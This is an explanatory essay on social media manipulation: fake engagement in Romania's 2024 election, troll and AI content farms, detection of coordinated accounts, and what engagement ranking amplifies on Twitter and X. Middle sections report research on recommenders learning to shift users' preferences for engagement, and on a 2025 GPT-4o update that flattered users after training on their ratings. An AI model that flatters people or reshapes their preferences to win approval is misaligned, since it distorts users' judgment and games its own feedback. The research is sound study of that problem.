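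TikTok later reported that by 7 January 2025 it had banned a network of 27,217 accounts. Somebody had paid a seller of fake engagement to run the accounts, which had about three followers each and posted comments instead of videos. TikTok said the network mainly promoted AUR, a nationalist party, and Georgescu to a smaller extent. VSquare, an investigative outlet, says TikTok's covert-operations report linked the network to support for Georgescu. The total is close to the disputed 25,000, but nobody has shown that these were the same accounts, and TikTok did not say how many of the comments came before the vote.

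Smaller fake networks promoted at least three other candidates or parties, including the National Liberals. TikTok also blocked nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania from September to early December, but did not link them to any candidate. Because fake activity was common and supported several sides, it is harder to attribute Georgescu's rise to fake activity alone.

Russia's role is also unsettled. The declassified files suggested Russian involvement but did not state it outright, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*. TikTok could not identify who directed the large commenting network. Nicușor Dan, who won the 2025 rerun, argued in response to the committee that Russian interference was well documented and went beyond one platform, Dumitrescu reports in *US House of Representatives*. The European Commission's inquiry into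 TikTok was still open in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

### Troll-operated pages and AI content farms

Hidden operators can also reach large audiences without faking reactions. In October 2019 Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, wrote an internal report on pages run by troll farms, groups that produce provocative posts professionally and conceal who they are. Many were in Eastern Europe. Karen Hao, who published the findings in MIT Technology Review in 2021, reported that the troll farms' posts reached 140 million Americans a month, and that 75 per cent of them had never followed any of the pages. Troll farms ran all 15 of the largest pages aimed at Christian Americans and 10 of the 15 largest aimed at Black Americans.

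Monthly reach counts anyone who saw even one post, so 140 million doesn't mean 140 million regular readers. The 75 per cent figure is more informative. Most of these people saw the posts because Facebook's system had put them in the feed. The system chose the posts because other real people had reacted to similar material, so removing every fake like from Facebook would not have solved the problem.

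Image generators have since made the material cheaper to produce. In a 2024 study for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some pages sent visitors to websites full of advertisements, and others tried to sell products that did not exist. One image was among the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with about 40 million views. Many commenters did not seem to realise that the images were artificial.

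404 Media reported in 2024 that Facebook was paying some people who made these images, through a bonus programme for popular posts. The images are mass-produced engagement bait, usually with no political aim. In the earlier model of quality and gaming, AI makes gaming easier, and payouts tied to popularity increase the reward.

### AI-written posts from real and fake accounts

Large campaigns used to be fairly easy to spot because their organisers reused the same text. Rewriting each message by hand took time, so organisers had to choose between volume and variety, but language models let them have both. EPDE (2026), a group of European election observers, describes an April 2026 report by NATO's strategic communications centre in which the main concern is artificial amplification by customised systems built on models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

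Kunst and colleagues are more worried about real accounts. They use "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which an app sends each supporter a message that AI has rewritten in that person's style, and the supporter posts it as their own. One such product, LogiVote, writes a different comment for each user and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates content at scale.

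These examples show that the tools exist and that campaigns buy them, but not how much extra reach the tools produce. Some of the evidence on what they can do comes from marketing material. The ethics are also less clear than with fake accounts. Someone who agrees with a party and posts its words is doing roughly what people with printed placards do, except that the coordination is harder for readers to see.

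### How platforms detect coordination

Most detection methods look for similarities that would be rare among accounts run by independent people. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a group of 68 accounts, 21 of which had usernames made of "user" and a long number. The group also posted identical content at the same times and used similar synthetic voices. Accounts in another group promoted the same web page and posted within five minutes of each other.

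Careful operators avoid such obvious links. TikTok (2024) said that suspicious behaviour visible from outside is usually not part of a covert influence network, and that finding those networks usually takes an in-depth technical investigation. New accounts also replace old ones quickly. For Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules*, researchers reported 47 suspicious Romanian accounts to TikTok on 28 November 2024, and TikTok removed 41. On 3 December the researchers found another 48, several of which had gained thousands of followers within days.

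Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, start from the totals instead of the accounts. Their reasoning is that a campaign has to change some total, such as a product's mix of star ratings, even if each account behaves normally. The method has two stages:

1. For each period, it compares the mix of ratings with the usual mix, using a distance that reflects how many ratings would have to change and by how much. It then subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce. The result, *d*, is positive when the ratings look stranger than expected.
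2. Only then does it look at who took part. Each account's score is the sum of the *d* values for its ratings.

account score = Σ (aₜ × dₜ)

Here aₜ is the number of ratings the account gave in period *t*. Suppose the mix of ratings was normal, and then six out of 30 change from four stars to five. That alone raises the value by 6/30 = 0.2. An account that takes part in eight such attacks accumulates these increases, while an honest reviewer's positive and negative values should roughly cancel.

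Guo and colleagues tested a method for detecting fake accounts by planting false ratings in real Amazon review histories. When each fake account was used once, the method's scores distinguished fake accounts from historical reviewers no better than chance. With 16 uses, a fake account outscored a historical one 79.7 per cent of the time, though the fakes were also unusually active. To control for activity, the researchers gave each fake account a twin with exactly the same activity but no manipulated ratings. The method ranked a fake account above a twin 74.4 per cent of the time.

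The score is useful as a lead for investigators but far from proof. In a search through about 1.68 million accounts, the researchers needed 5,144 checks to find half of the fakes with the score, but only 907 when they started with the most active accounts. Counting reviews worked well because eight was an unusually high number in these data. Among accounts that had all written exactly eight reviews, counting could not distinguish the fakes, but the score ranked the typical fake above about 93 per cent of the rest.

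Ordinary changes in taste can also look like an attack. In later reviews that nobody had altered, the average distortion was 0.104, compared with 0.076 from the planted attack. A platform therefore needs further checks before treating an unusual total as evidence of an attack. A campaign that never pauses can also escape detection, because honest users see the same distorted totals as fake ones. In a separate simulation, the score separated fake users from honest ones almost perfectly when a campaign was active 70 per cent of the time, but no better than chance when it was always active.

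Guo and colleagues exclude one-off attacks and campaigns that use disposable accounts. In Romania, the method might have worked on the engagement seller's accounts if they commented on many videos. It would probably have missed influencers who each posted one or two paid videos from an account they had owned for years. Payment records were better evidence there than the ranking data.

Platforms could also reduce the reward for manipulation without identifying who is behind it. In the CoSimRec simulations, lowering the scores of items that drew suspiciously synchronised activity reduced the targeted items' exposure in all six settings where attacks had worked. Making the recommendation lists more varied often did nothing or made things worse. But the simulated platform recognised synchronised activity without error. Li and colleagues warn that fans, protesters and people responding to an emergency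 also act in unison, and they recommend checks and extra friction rather than automatic suppression.

### Reach is not persuasion

None of this evidence measures whether campaigns change anyone's mind. Li and colleagues state that exposure is only an opportunity to see something, and the same caution applies to elections. Georgescu's support rose during the TikTok campaign, but there was no comparable group of Romanians who were not exposed to it, and people may have searched for him because they had heard his support was rising.

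Many of the views may also have come too late to influence the vote. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) puts the total at 1.4 billion, but the interior ministry said that views surged to hundreds of millions after 25 November. The ministry had identified no artificial amplification campaign on TikTok before then.

A later campaign shows that a high view count is weak evidence of influence. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) identified 212 accounts on Facebook, TikTok and Instagram that had published 8,514 coordinated posts, many of them during the 2025 rerun. The posts supported the nationalist George Simion and received at least 16 million views, or about 1,900 each. Simion lost, but the posts may still have won him some votes, and we can't tell from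 a single result how the election would have gone without them.

This objection is strong against the claim that a manipulated feed decided an election, but weaker against the claim that false signals can distort a feed, because a coordinated post takes another post's place whether or not it persuades anybody. The owner of an AI content farm doesn't need to persuade people, since the money comes from views and clicks.

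## Whether a recommender can manipulate its own users

Fake accounts and covert campaigns raise a post's score by giving the recommender false signals about what people want. A recommender could also raise its own scores by changing what people want. This could happen without any outsider, and without anyone at the company planning it, if the training process favoured recommendations that turn users into people who click more.

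The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of the claim that recommenders manipulate their users in his book *Human Compatible*. He argued that the best way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences so that they "become more predictable", and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), zdgroff accepted that this could happen in principle but doubted that existing systems did it. A commenter, reallyeli, offered the simpler explanation that people click on extreme content, so a feed that maximises clicks shows it, whether or not it changes anyone's preferences.

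A preference shift is a change in how much a user values different kinds of content. Some shifts would happen without a recommender, as when new parents become interested in prams. A recommender induces a shift if the user's preferences would have developed differently without it. Every feed probably does this to some extent. Russell makes the stronger claim that training favours certain recommendations because of the shifts they cause.

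### How far ahead the system counts

A system has an incentive to do whatever raises the score that its training rewards. Whether it has an incentive to change users depends largely on its horizon, or how far ahead it counts the results of a recommendation. X's formula counts only a viewer's predicted actions on one post. Systems with longer horizons typically use reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise its total score over many steps.

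Suppose an app recommends one video today and one tomorrow, and is scored on how many of them the user watches. A comedy clip has a 50 per cent chance of being watched on either day. The first part of a series about a conspiracy theory has a 40 per cent chance, but anyone who watches it has a 90 per cent chance of watching the second part tomorrow. Anyone who skips it gets a comedy clip tomorrow.

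| First video | Expected views today | Expected views tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Conspiracy series | 0.40 | (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.66 | 1.06 |

A system that counts only today's view picks the comedy clip, while one that counts both days equally picks the conspiracy series, because the series loses 0.10 views today and gains 0.16 tomorrow. To make that choice, the system needs only records in which people who watched the first part watched more afterwards, not any concept of a conspiracy or a belief.

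A one-step system has no incentive to give up a view now to get more later, but it can still change people by accident or gain from influence that works immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. A one-step system favours clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for a system to give up views now in order to change users in ways that bring more views later.

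Companies can also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. If engineers try several versions of a one-step model and keep the one with the best results after a month, they are selecting for effects that take a month to appear. Platforms do something similar when they use experiments to choose ranking weights.

### Simulated users who change

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what this outer loop of selection can do. They point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by making them easier to predict. It could make them easier to predict by changing their interests, or by driving away the people whose clicks are hard to predict.

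In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round, so a program that learned only from its current points should have refused. Programs using a basic learning method almost always refused. The researchers then trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each program still learned only from its current points. Q-learning, another standard method, produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs without any such replacement. Training a system only on immediate rewards is therefore not always enough to make it short-sighted.

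The same team built a toy news feed in which showing a topic raised a simulated user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Adding the outer loop made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers had built the shifts into the simulation, so the result shows only that a training method can enlarge them. They also tried rotating the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news feed.

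*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses "user tampering" to mean a recommender's strategic influence on a user's opinions to get more engagement later. The paper identifies tampering by comparing a system's recommendations with those it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect later preferences. This comparison addresses reallyeli's objection, because a feed that showed extreme content only for the immediate clicks would show it in both cases.

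Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users and trained a system to recommend each of them 30 articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They used simulated users because the effect of recommendations on real people can't be switched off. The "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

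With left-wing users, the system showed left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. It then mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist user, whom the system could not polarise, mostly got centrist articles.

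A much simpler program earned similar rewards by recommending the first ten articles at random and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a reason for more concern, because training repeatedly produced tampering even though other strategies were nearly as good. The similar rewards could also mean that a company would lose little by preventing tampering. But the comparison is imperfect, because about a third of the random articles came from the opposing side and would have polarised users too.

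*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to measure how recommenders shift users' preferences and to train a system to avoid causing such shifts. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

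The researchers valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at that moment, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. They used the random feed as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

| Ranking | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
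| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would originally have found worthless. The one-step system shifted users' choices in the same direction, but less. The penalty prevented most of the shift and lowered engagement by about 30 per cent. The paper describes this loss as slight, but few companies would agree.

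A real company would also have to infer preferences from clicks. When the researchers did this, they still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But they estimated the unpenalised system's total across the three measures at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36, so a company relying on the estimate would have underestimated the problem.

In all three studies, the researchers chose their own assumptions about how recommendations change people. Carroll and his co-authors also say that they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate users. The simulations show that recommenders trained with common methods can exploit users who are easy to change, but they don't measure how easy real users are to change.

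### Evidence from real platforms

Platforms already use systems that optimise for more than the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video platform, in which a system that optimised for the whole session increased views of at least ten seconds by 15.81 per cent compared with a one-step system. On the Chinese app Kuaishou, a system designed around lasting relationships between users and creators raised watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes Pinterest's test of a method that rewards longer-term engagement.

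Engagement would rise whether these systems matched people's tastes better or changed them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about a deployed video recommender that counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. In live tests, the recommender suggested a wider range of videos and increased watch time, but the tests did not isolate any benefit from shaping what users would do later.

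A large experiment in India suggests that users' tastes are hard to change. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like platform that replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million users with randomly chosen posts and kept the usual ranking for 6 million others. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts, defined as abusive political posts aimed at India's Muslim minority. They shared 20 per cent fewer, but were 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Those who had previously seen few toxic posts now saw more, but did not share more. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, although Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, did find shifts in attitudes on X.

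Kalra estimates that a 1 per cent fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that feeds can easily change people. But the experiment tested whether removing a ranking changes behaviour within a month, and tastes that developed over years might take longer to fade. The model behind the 0.16 figure also assumes that users' underlying preferences are fixed.

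A second experiment shows that a brief change to a feed can have lasting effects even if users' tastes don't change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video app that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The app raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. In the campaign week, their late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their overall use by 2.18 per cent. Usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

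The campaign was meant to get people to sleep, but it kept them up. Luo and colleagues argue that some users already liked celebrity videos, but the feed had shown them too few to learn this. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity videos. If so, the recommender detected an existing preference rather than creating one. A newly acquired taste could also have made people watch more and led the recommender to adjust, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

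Chatbots offer a clearer real case of software that gains approval by influencing the people who give it. Developers train many chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Later that year, researchers led by Myra Cheng at Stanford reported that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better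 and were more willing to use it again. Each flattering answer can earn its own good rating, so the incentive to flatter exists even if a chatbot isn't trained for long-term results.

### When influence counts as manipulation

The numbers in the earlier example would be the same if the conspiracy series were a Spanish course. The system would still give up a view today to make the user more engaged tomorrow, but few people would call that manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which is useful only if it changes what pupils believe.

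Some philosophers say that manipulation has to be intentional. Others accept less, such as pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if its behaviour is best understood as planning for how that effect serves an objective. This definition doesn't require software to have a mind, and it excludes accidents, such as a harmful recommendation that a system makes at random while exploring. But there is no agreed way to measure such planning, especially inside a large neural network.

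The law could instead look at the company. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which mainly concerns chatbots, suggests inferring intent from the designers' aims, or asking whether they could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence law. The company behind the app with the sleep reminders did not intend to keep people awake. If it had seen the results and then kept the retrained feed, its defence would be much weaker.

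Another proposed requirement is that the influence be covert. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and his co-authors argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced, which leaves "manipulation" to mean influence that people don't notice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) objects that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target knows exactly what is happening. It's also unclear how much a user has to know before an influence stops being covert. Most people realise that a feed responds to their clicks, but not that it might show them a particular video because of what that video will make them watch next week.

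Consent explains the difference between the Spanish course and the conspiracy series better than secrecy does. A learner asks to be changed, whereas someone looking for comedy doesn't ask to become a conspiracy theorist. Acquired tastes are harder to classify, because people often come to love music or food they would never have requested. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, then ask afterwards whether they approve of how their habits changed. But the second answer is weak evidence if the recommender has also changed the standards they judge by.

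### Which of a user's preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem in their 2024 paper with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first recommendation is worth −100 to him and converts him, after which each one is worth 100. If the system scores each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him produces a positive total from the third recommendation onward, even though every recommendation makes him worse off by his original standards.

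The paper compares eight ways to decide which preferences count and finds problems with all of them. These are five:

| Preferences that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | Converting Bob is worthwhile |
| Those the user started with | The system may hold back people who change their minds for good reasons |
| Those the user ends up with | Almost any influence is acceptable if the user finally approves |
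| Those the user would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |

The two-selves model takes the last approach by treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Serving a person's starting preferences can also make them miserable. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

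Carroll and his co-authors also propose allowing influence only if every version of the user would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, but when the versions disagree strongly, it may rule out everything except doing nothing. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a feed, because a random feed, a chronological feed and no app could each leave the same person with different tastes.

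## What engagement ranking amplifies

Judging what a feed amplifies, like judging how it changes people, requires a comparison with what the feed would otherwise have shown. Amplification is the extra exposure that ranking gives a post compared with a stated baseline. Researchers have used different baselines, which is one reason some find that ranking promotes anger and extreme politics while others find that it reduces them.

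### Choosing a baseline

Suppose 10 per cent of all the posts on a platform are angry. One user follows angrier accounts than most, so 20 per cent of the posts in that user's chronological feed are angry. In the ranked feed the share is 25 per cent, and it would be 22 per cent if the company left predicted replies out of the score. With these invented numbers, one feed has three levels of amplification:

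| Baseline | Angry posts in baseline | Amplification | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection of all posts | 10% | +150% | The user's choice of accounts, and ranking |
| Chronological feed | 20% | +25% | Ranking, and any posts it brings in from strangers |
| Ranked feed without predicted replies | 22% | +14% | The reply signal |

Two-thirds of the gap between the ranked feed and the random one comes from the accounts the user chose to follow.

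A chronological baseline takes that choice into account, but it isn't neutral. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) points out that people tend to follow accounts that ranking has already shown them, and that people who post may learn to produce what it rewards. A chronological feed therefore contains some of the effects of ranking, so the comparison can understate them. The two feeds also draw on different posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) notes that X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures everything that changes when a user switches feeds, not just the order of posts.

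Personalised ranking can look protective when compared with random selection. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) measured how often recommenders suggested works with content warnings, relative to how often such works appeared in each user's history. On data from the fan-fiction site AO3, random recommendations amplified these works most, while a personalised recommender reduced their share. Many works in that collection carry warnings, and random selection doesn't account for readers who avoid them.

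The result can also depend on whether researchers measure amplification for groups or for individuals. In 2022 Ferenc Huszár and colleagues published an experiment in which Twitter had kept about 2 million users on chronological feeds. Ranking amplified right-leaning parties more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied. But the experiment showed no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification, as *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) points out. Both results can be true if a few widely seen politicians account for much of a party's total.

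### Anger and hostility in Twitter feeds

The audit by Milli and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of what ranking shows people with what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while a screen hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

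Participants then saw the tweets from both feeds in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, said whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and reported how it made them feel about each side. Because each person judged both feeds, differences between people could not explain the results.

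| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
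| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62 per cent of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. For hostility to the other side, the figures were 46 and 38 per cent. Ranking increased the share of angry political tweets people saw, but more than half of the political tweets from accounts they had chosen to follow were angry even without it.

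The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. Readers did feel slightly happier (0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. A formula that adds up reactions should produce roughly this result, a feed that provokes stronger reactions of every kind.

When asked what they wanted to see, participants liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Comparing the content of the two feeds couldn't by itself show that amplifying angrier tweets is a fault, because people may like the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for only those. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. So there is good evidence that engagement and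 stated preference differ for politics, but much less for the rest of the feed.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey, and people don't normally rate some twenty tweets in a row when they read a feed. The main results were similar when the language model GPT-4 labelled the tweets instead. The questions about political sides measured feelings straight after each tweet, which may not last. Measuring lasting effects on attitudes, which Gauthier and colleagues looked for on X, requires a different kind of experiment.

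### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also tested what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. They took the twenty or so tweets each person had judged, gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one, and readers had reported feeling happier after reading its tweets. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking.

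People may want to hear from their own political side. Milli and colleagues contrast this with the study by Agan and her co-authors, which found that Facebook's ranking favoured people of the user's own race more than users' ratings did. Milli's team suggests that people may favour their own political side more deliberately than their own race.

The small pool may also have exaggerated the side effect. About half of its tweets were there because they had scored well on predicted engagement, so it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not shift towards the reader's own side. But this test used people's actual answers, and a platform would have to rely on rough predictions for most of them.

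### Why right-leaning accounts gained on Twitter

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data to see which accounts gained from ranking. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones, then counted how many of these people saw each account in each feed.

Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter less than four months earlier, appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. Many of the other accounts that gained the most from ranking belonged to provocative commentators. Seven of the ten that lost the most belonged to news organisations, including the Associated Press, which reached 40 fewer people, and the New York Times, which reached 33 fewer. Right-leaning accounts gained regardless of the reader's party. They appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as expected from the accounts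 those Democrats followed.

Right-leaning accounts also differed in ways other than their politics, which could explain some of what looks like political bias. On average, 30 per cent of their tweets stirred up conflict, compared with 22 per cent for left-leaning accounts and 12 per cent for neutral ones. Musk had replied to or retweeted 17 per cent of the right-leaning accounts and 4 per cent of the left-leaning ones.

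Efstratiou and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 2,667 accounts to separate these influences:

| Characteristic of the account | Link with reach in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Musk had replied to it or retweeted it | Large gain |
| More tweets that stir up conflict | Gain |
| More political tweets | Loss |
| Official business or government label | Loss |
| Paid Twitter Blue badge | None detected |
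| Right-leaning | None detected |
| Left-leaning | Loss |

When the model included the other characteristics, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage. The apparent favouritism towards the right therefore seems to come largely from provocative posting and Musk's attention. The result for Twitter Blue is surprising, because the code Twitter published a month later raised the scores of subscribers' posts. The result fits Narayanan's warning that nobody can work out an account's audience from a multiplier.

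This doesn't show that Twitter is unbiased. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones, and the model doesn't explain why. If the owner's attention puts accounts into other people's feeds, and he mostly gives it to one side, that side gains more reach even if no code mentions politics. The study also can't establish causation. Musk may have replied to accounts that were already rising in his own feed, in which case his attention was partly a result of their reach. Using only the text, a language model judged which tweets stirred up conflict, and its labels agreed only moderately well with one researcher's on a sample of 200.

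### Users' values and the values X amplifies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared users' feeds with their basic values, which are more stable than ratings of single posts because those can depend on mood. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X reported how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security. A browser extension recorded their ranked feeds and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed.

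The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed. They excluded posts from accounts the user did not follow, so this baseline comes closer than the Twitter audit's to isolating how the algorithm selects posts. Ranking most favored posts about following rules, keeping society secure and respecting tradition, and it made posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature less likely to appear.

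People had mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation between a person's values and those in posts from followed accounts was 0.302, with no difference between the parties. The correlation with the values that ranking amplified was −0.150. The next table compares this with what people did in the 24 hours after the researchers recorded their feeds:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
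|---|---|---|
| Values that ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a second sample, the figures were −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported for Democrats but close to zero for Republicans. When asked which values they thought X amplified, both groups overestimated how well the feed matched their own.

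These correlations are weak and may describe X as a whole better than they describe anyone's own feed. The study appears to compare each person's values with a single list of the values X amplifies, estimated across all participants. If so, the gap between the parties could arise regardless of how individual Democrats behaved, because X promoted posts about tradition and security to everyone and Republicans care more about those things.

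*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested feeds that people ranked by values they had chosen and found no correlation between the new order and the engagement order.

### The proposed reply loop

Epstein and colleagues offer another explanation for the party gap. A Democrat might reply to a post that offends their values to argue with it. The system then predicts that this user will reply to similar posts. Because a predicted reply has a much larger weight than a predicted like, those posts rise in the user's feed and draw more replies. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded interactions, but their weight could give them a far larger share of the influence on ranking.

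In the study, people's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Only their replies did not, and the average correlation between replies and values was negative only among Democrats. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, which partly funded the study, therefore overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

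Even that result rests on only about 65 replies, or 6.8 per cent of the 961 interactions with value labels, which came from 149 people. The researchers also recorded the replies after the feeds, so the data can't show that replying changed what anyone saw next. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said the difference between the parties might instead reflect a larger supply of right-wing posts on X. To test the loop, researchers would have to change the weight on replies for a random group of users and track their feeds and behaviour.

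X has made a somewhat similar change. Nikita Bier responded to this study in August 2026 with a post blaming the reply predictor for "ragebait". Bier wrote that in July X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and that this "reduced ragebait by [an] order of magnitude". *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported that X also began in July to favour replies from people a user follows in the comments under a post.

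Boosting friends' posts could move strangers' provocative posts down the feed without lowering their scores. Feeds have limited space, and friends' posts would take the higher positions if they scored much higher. Suppose a stranger's provocative post gets 0.15 points from predicted replies and a friend's holiday photograph gets 0.02. If the boost raises the photograph's points to 0.30, it ranks above the provocative post, other things being equal.

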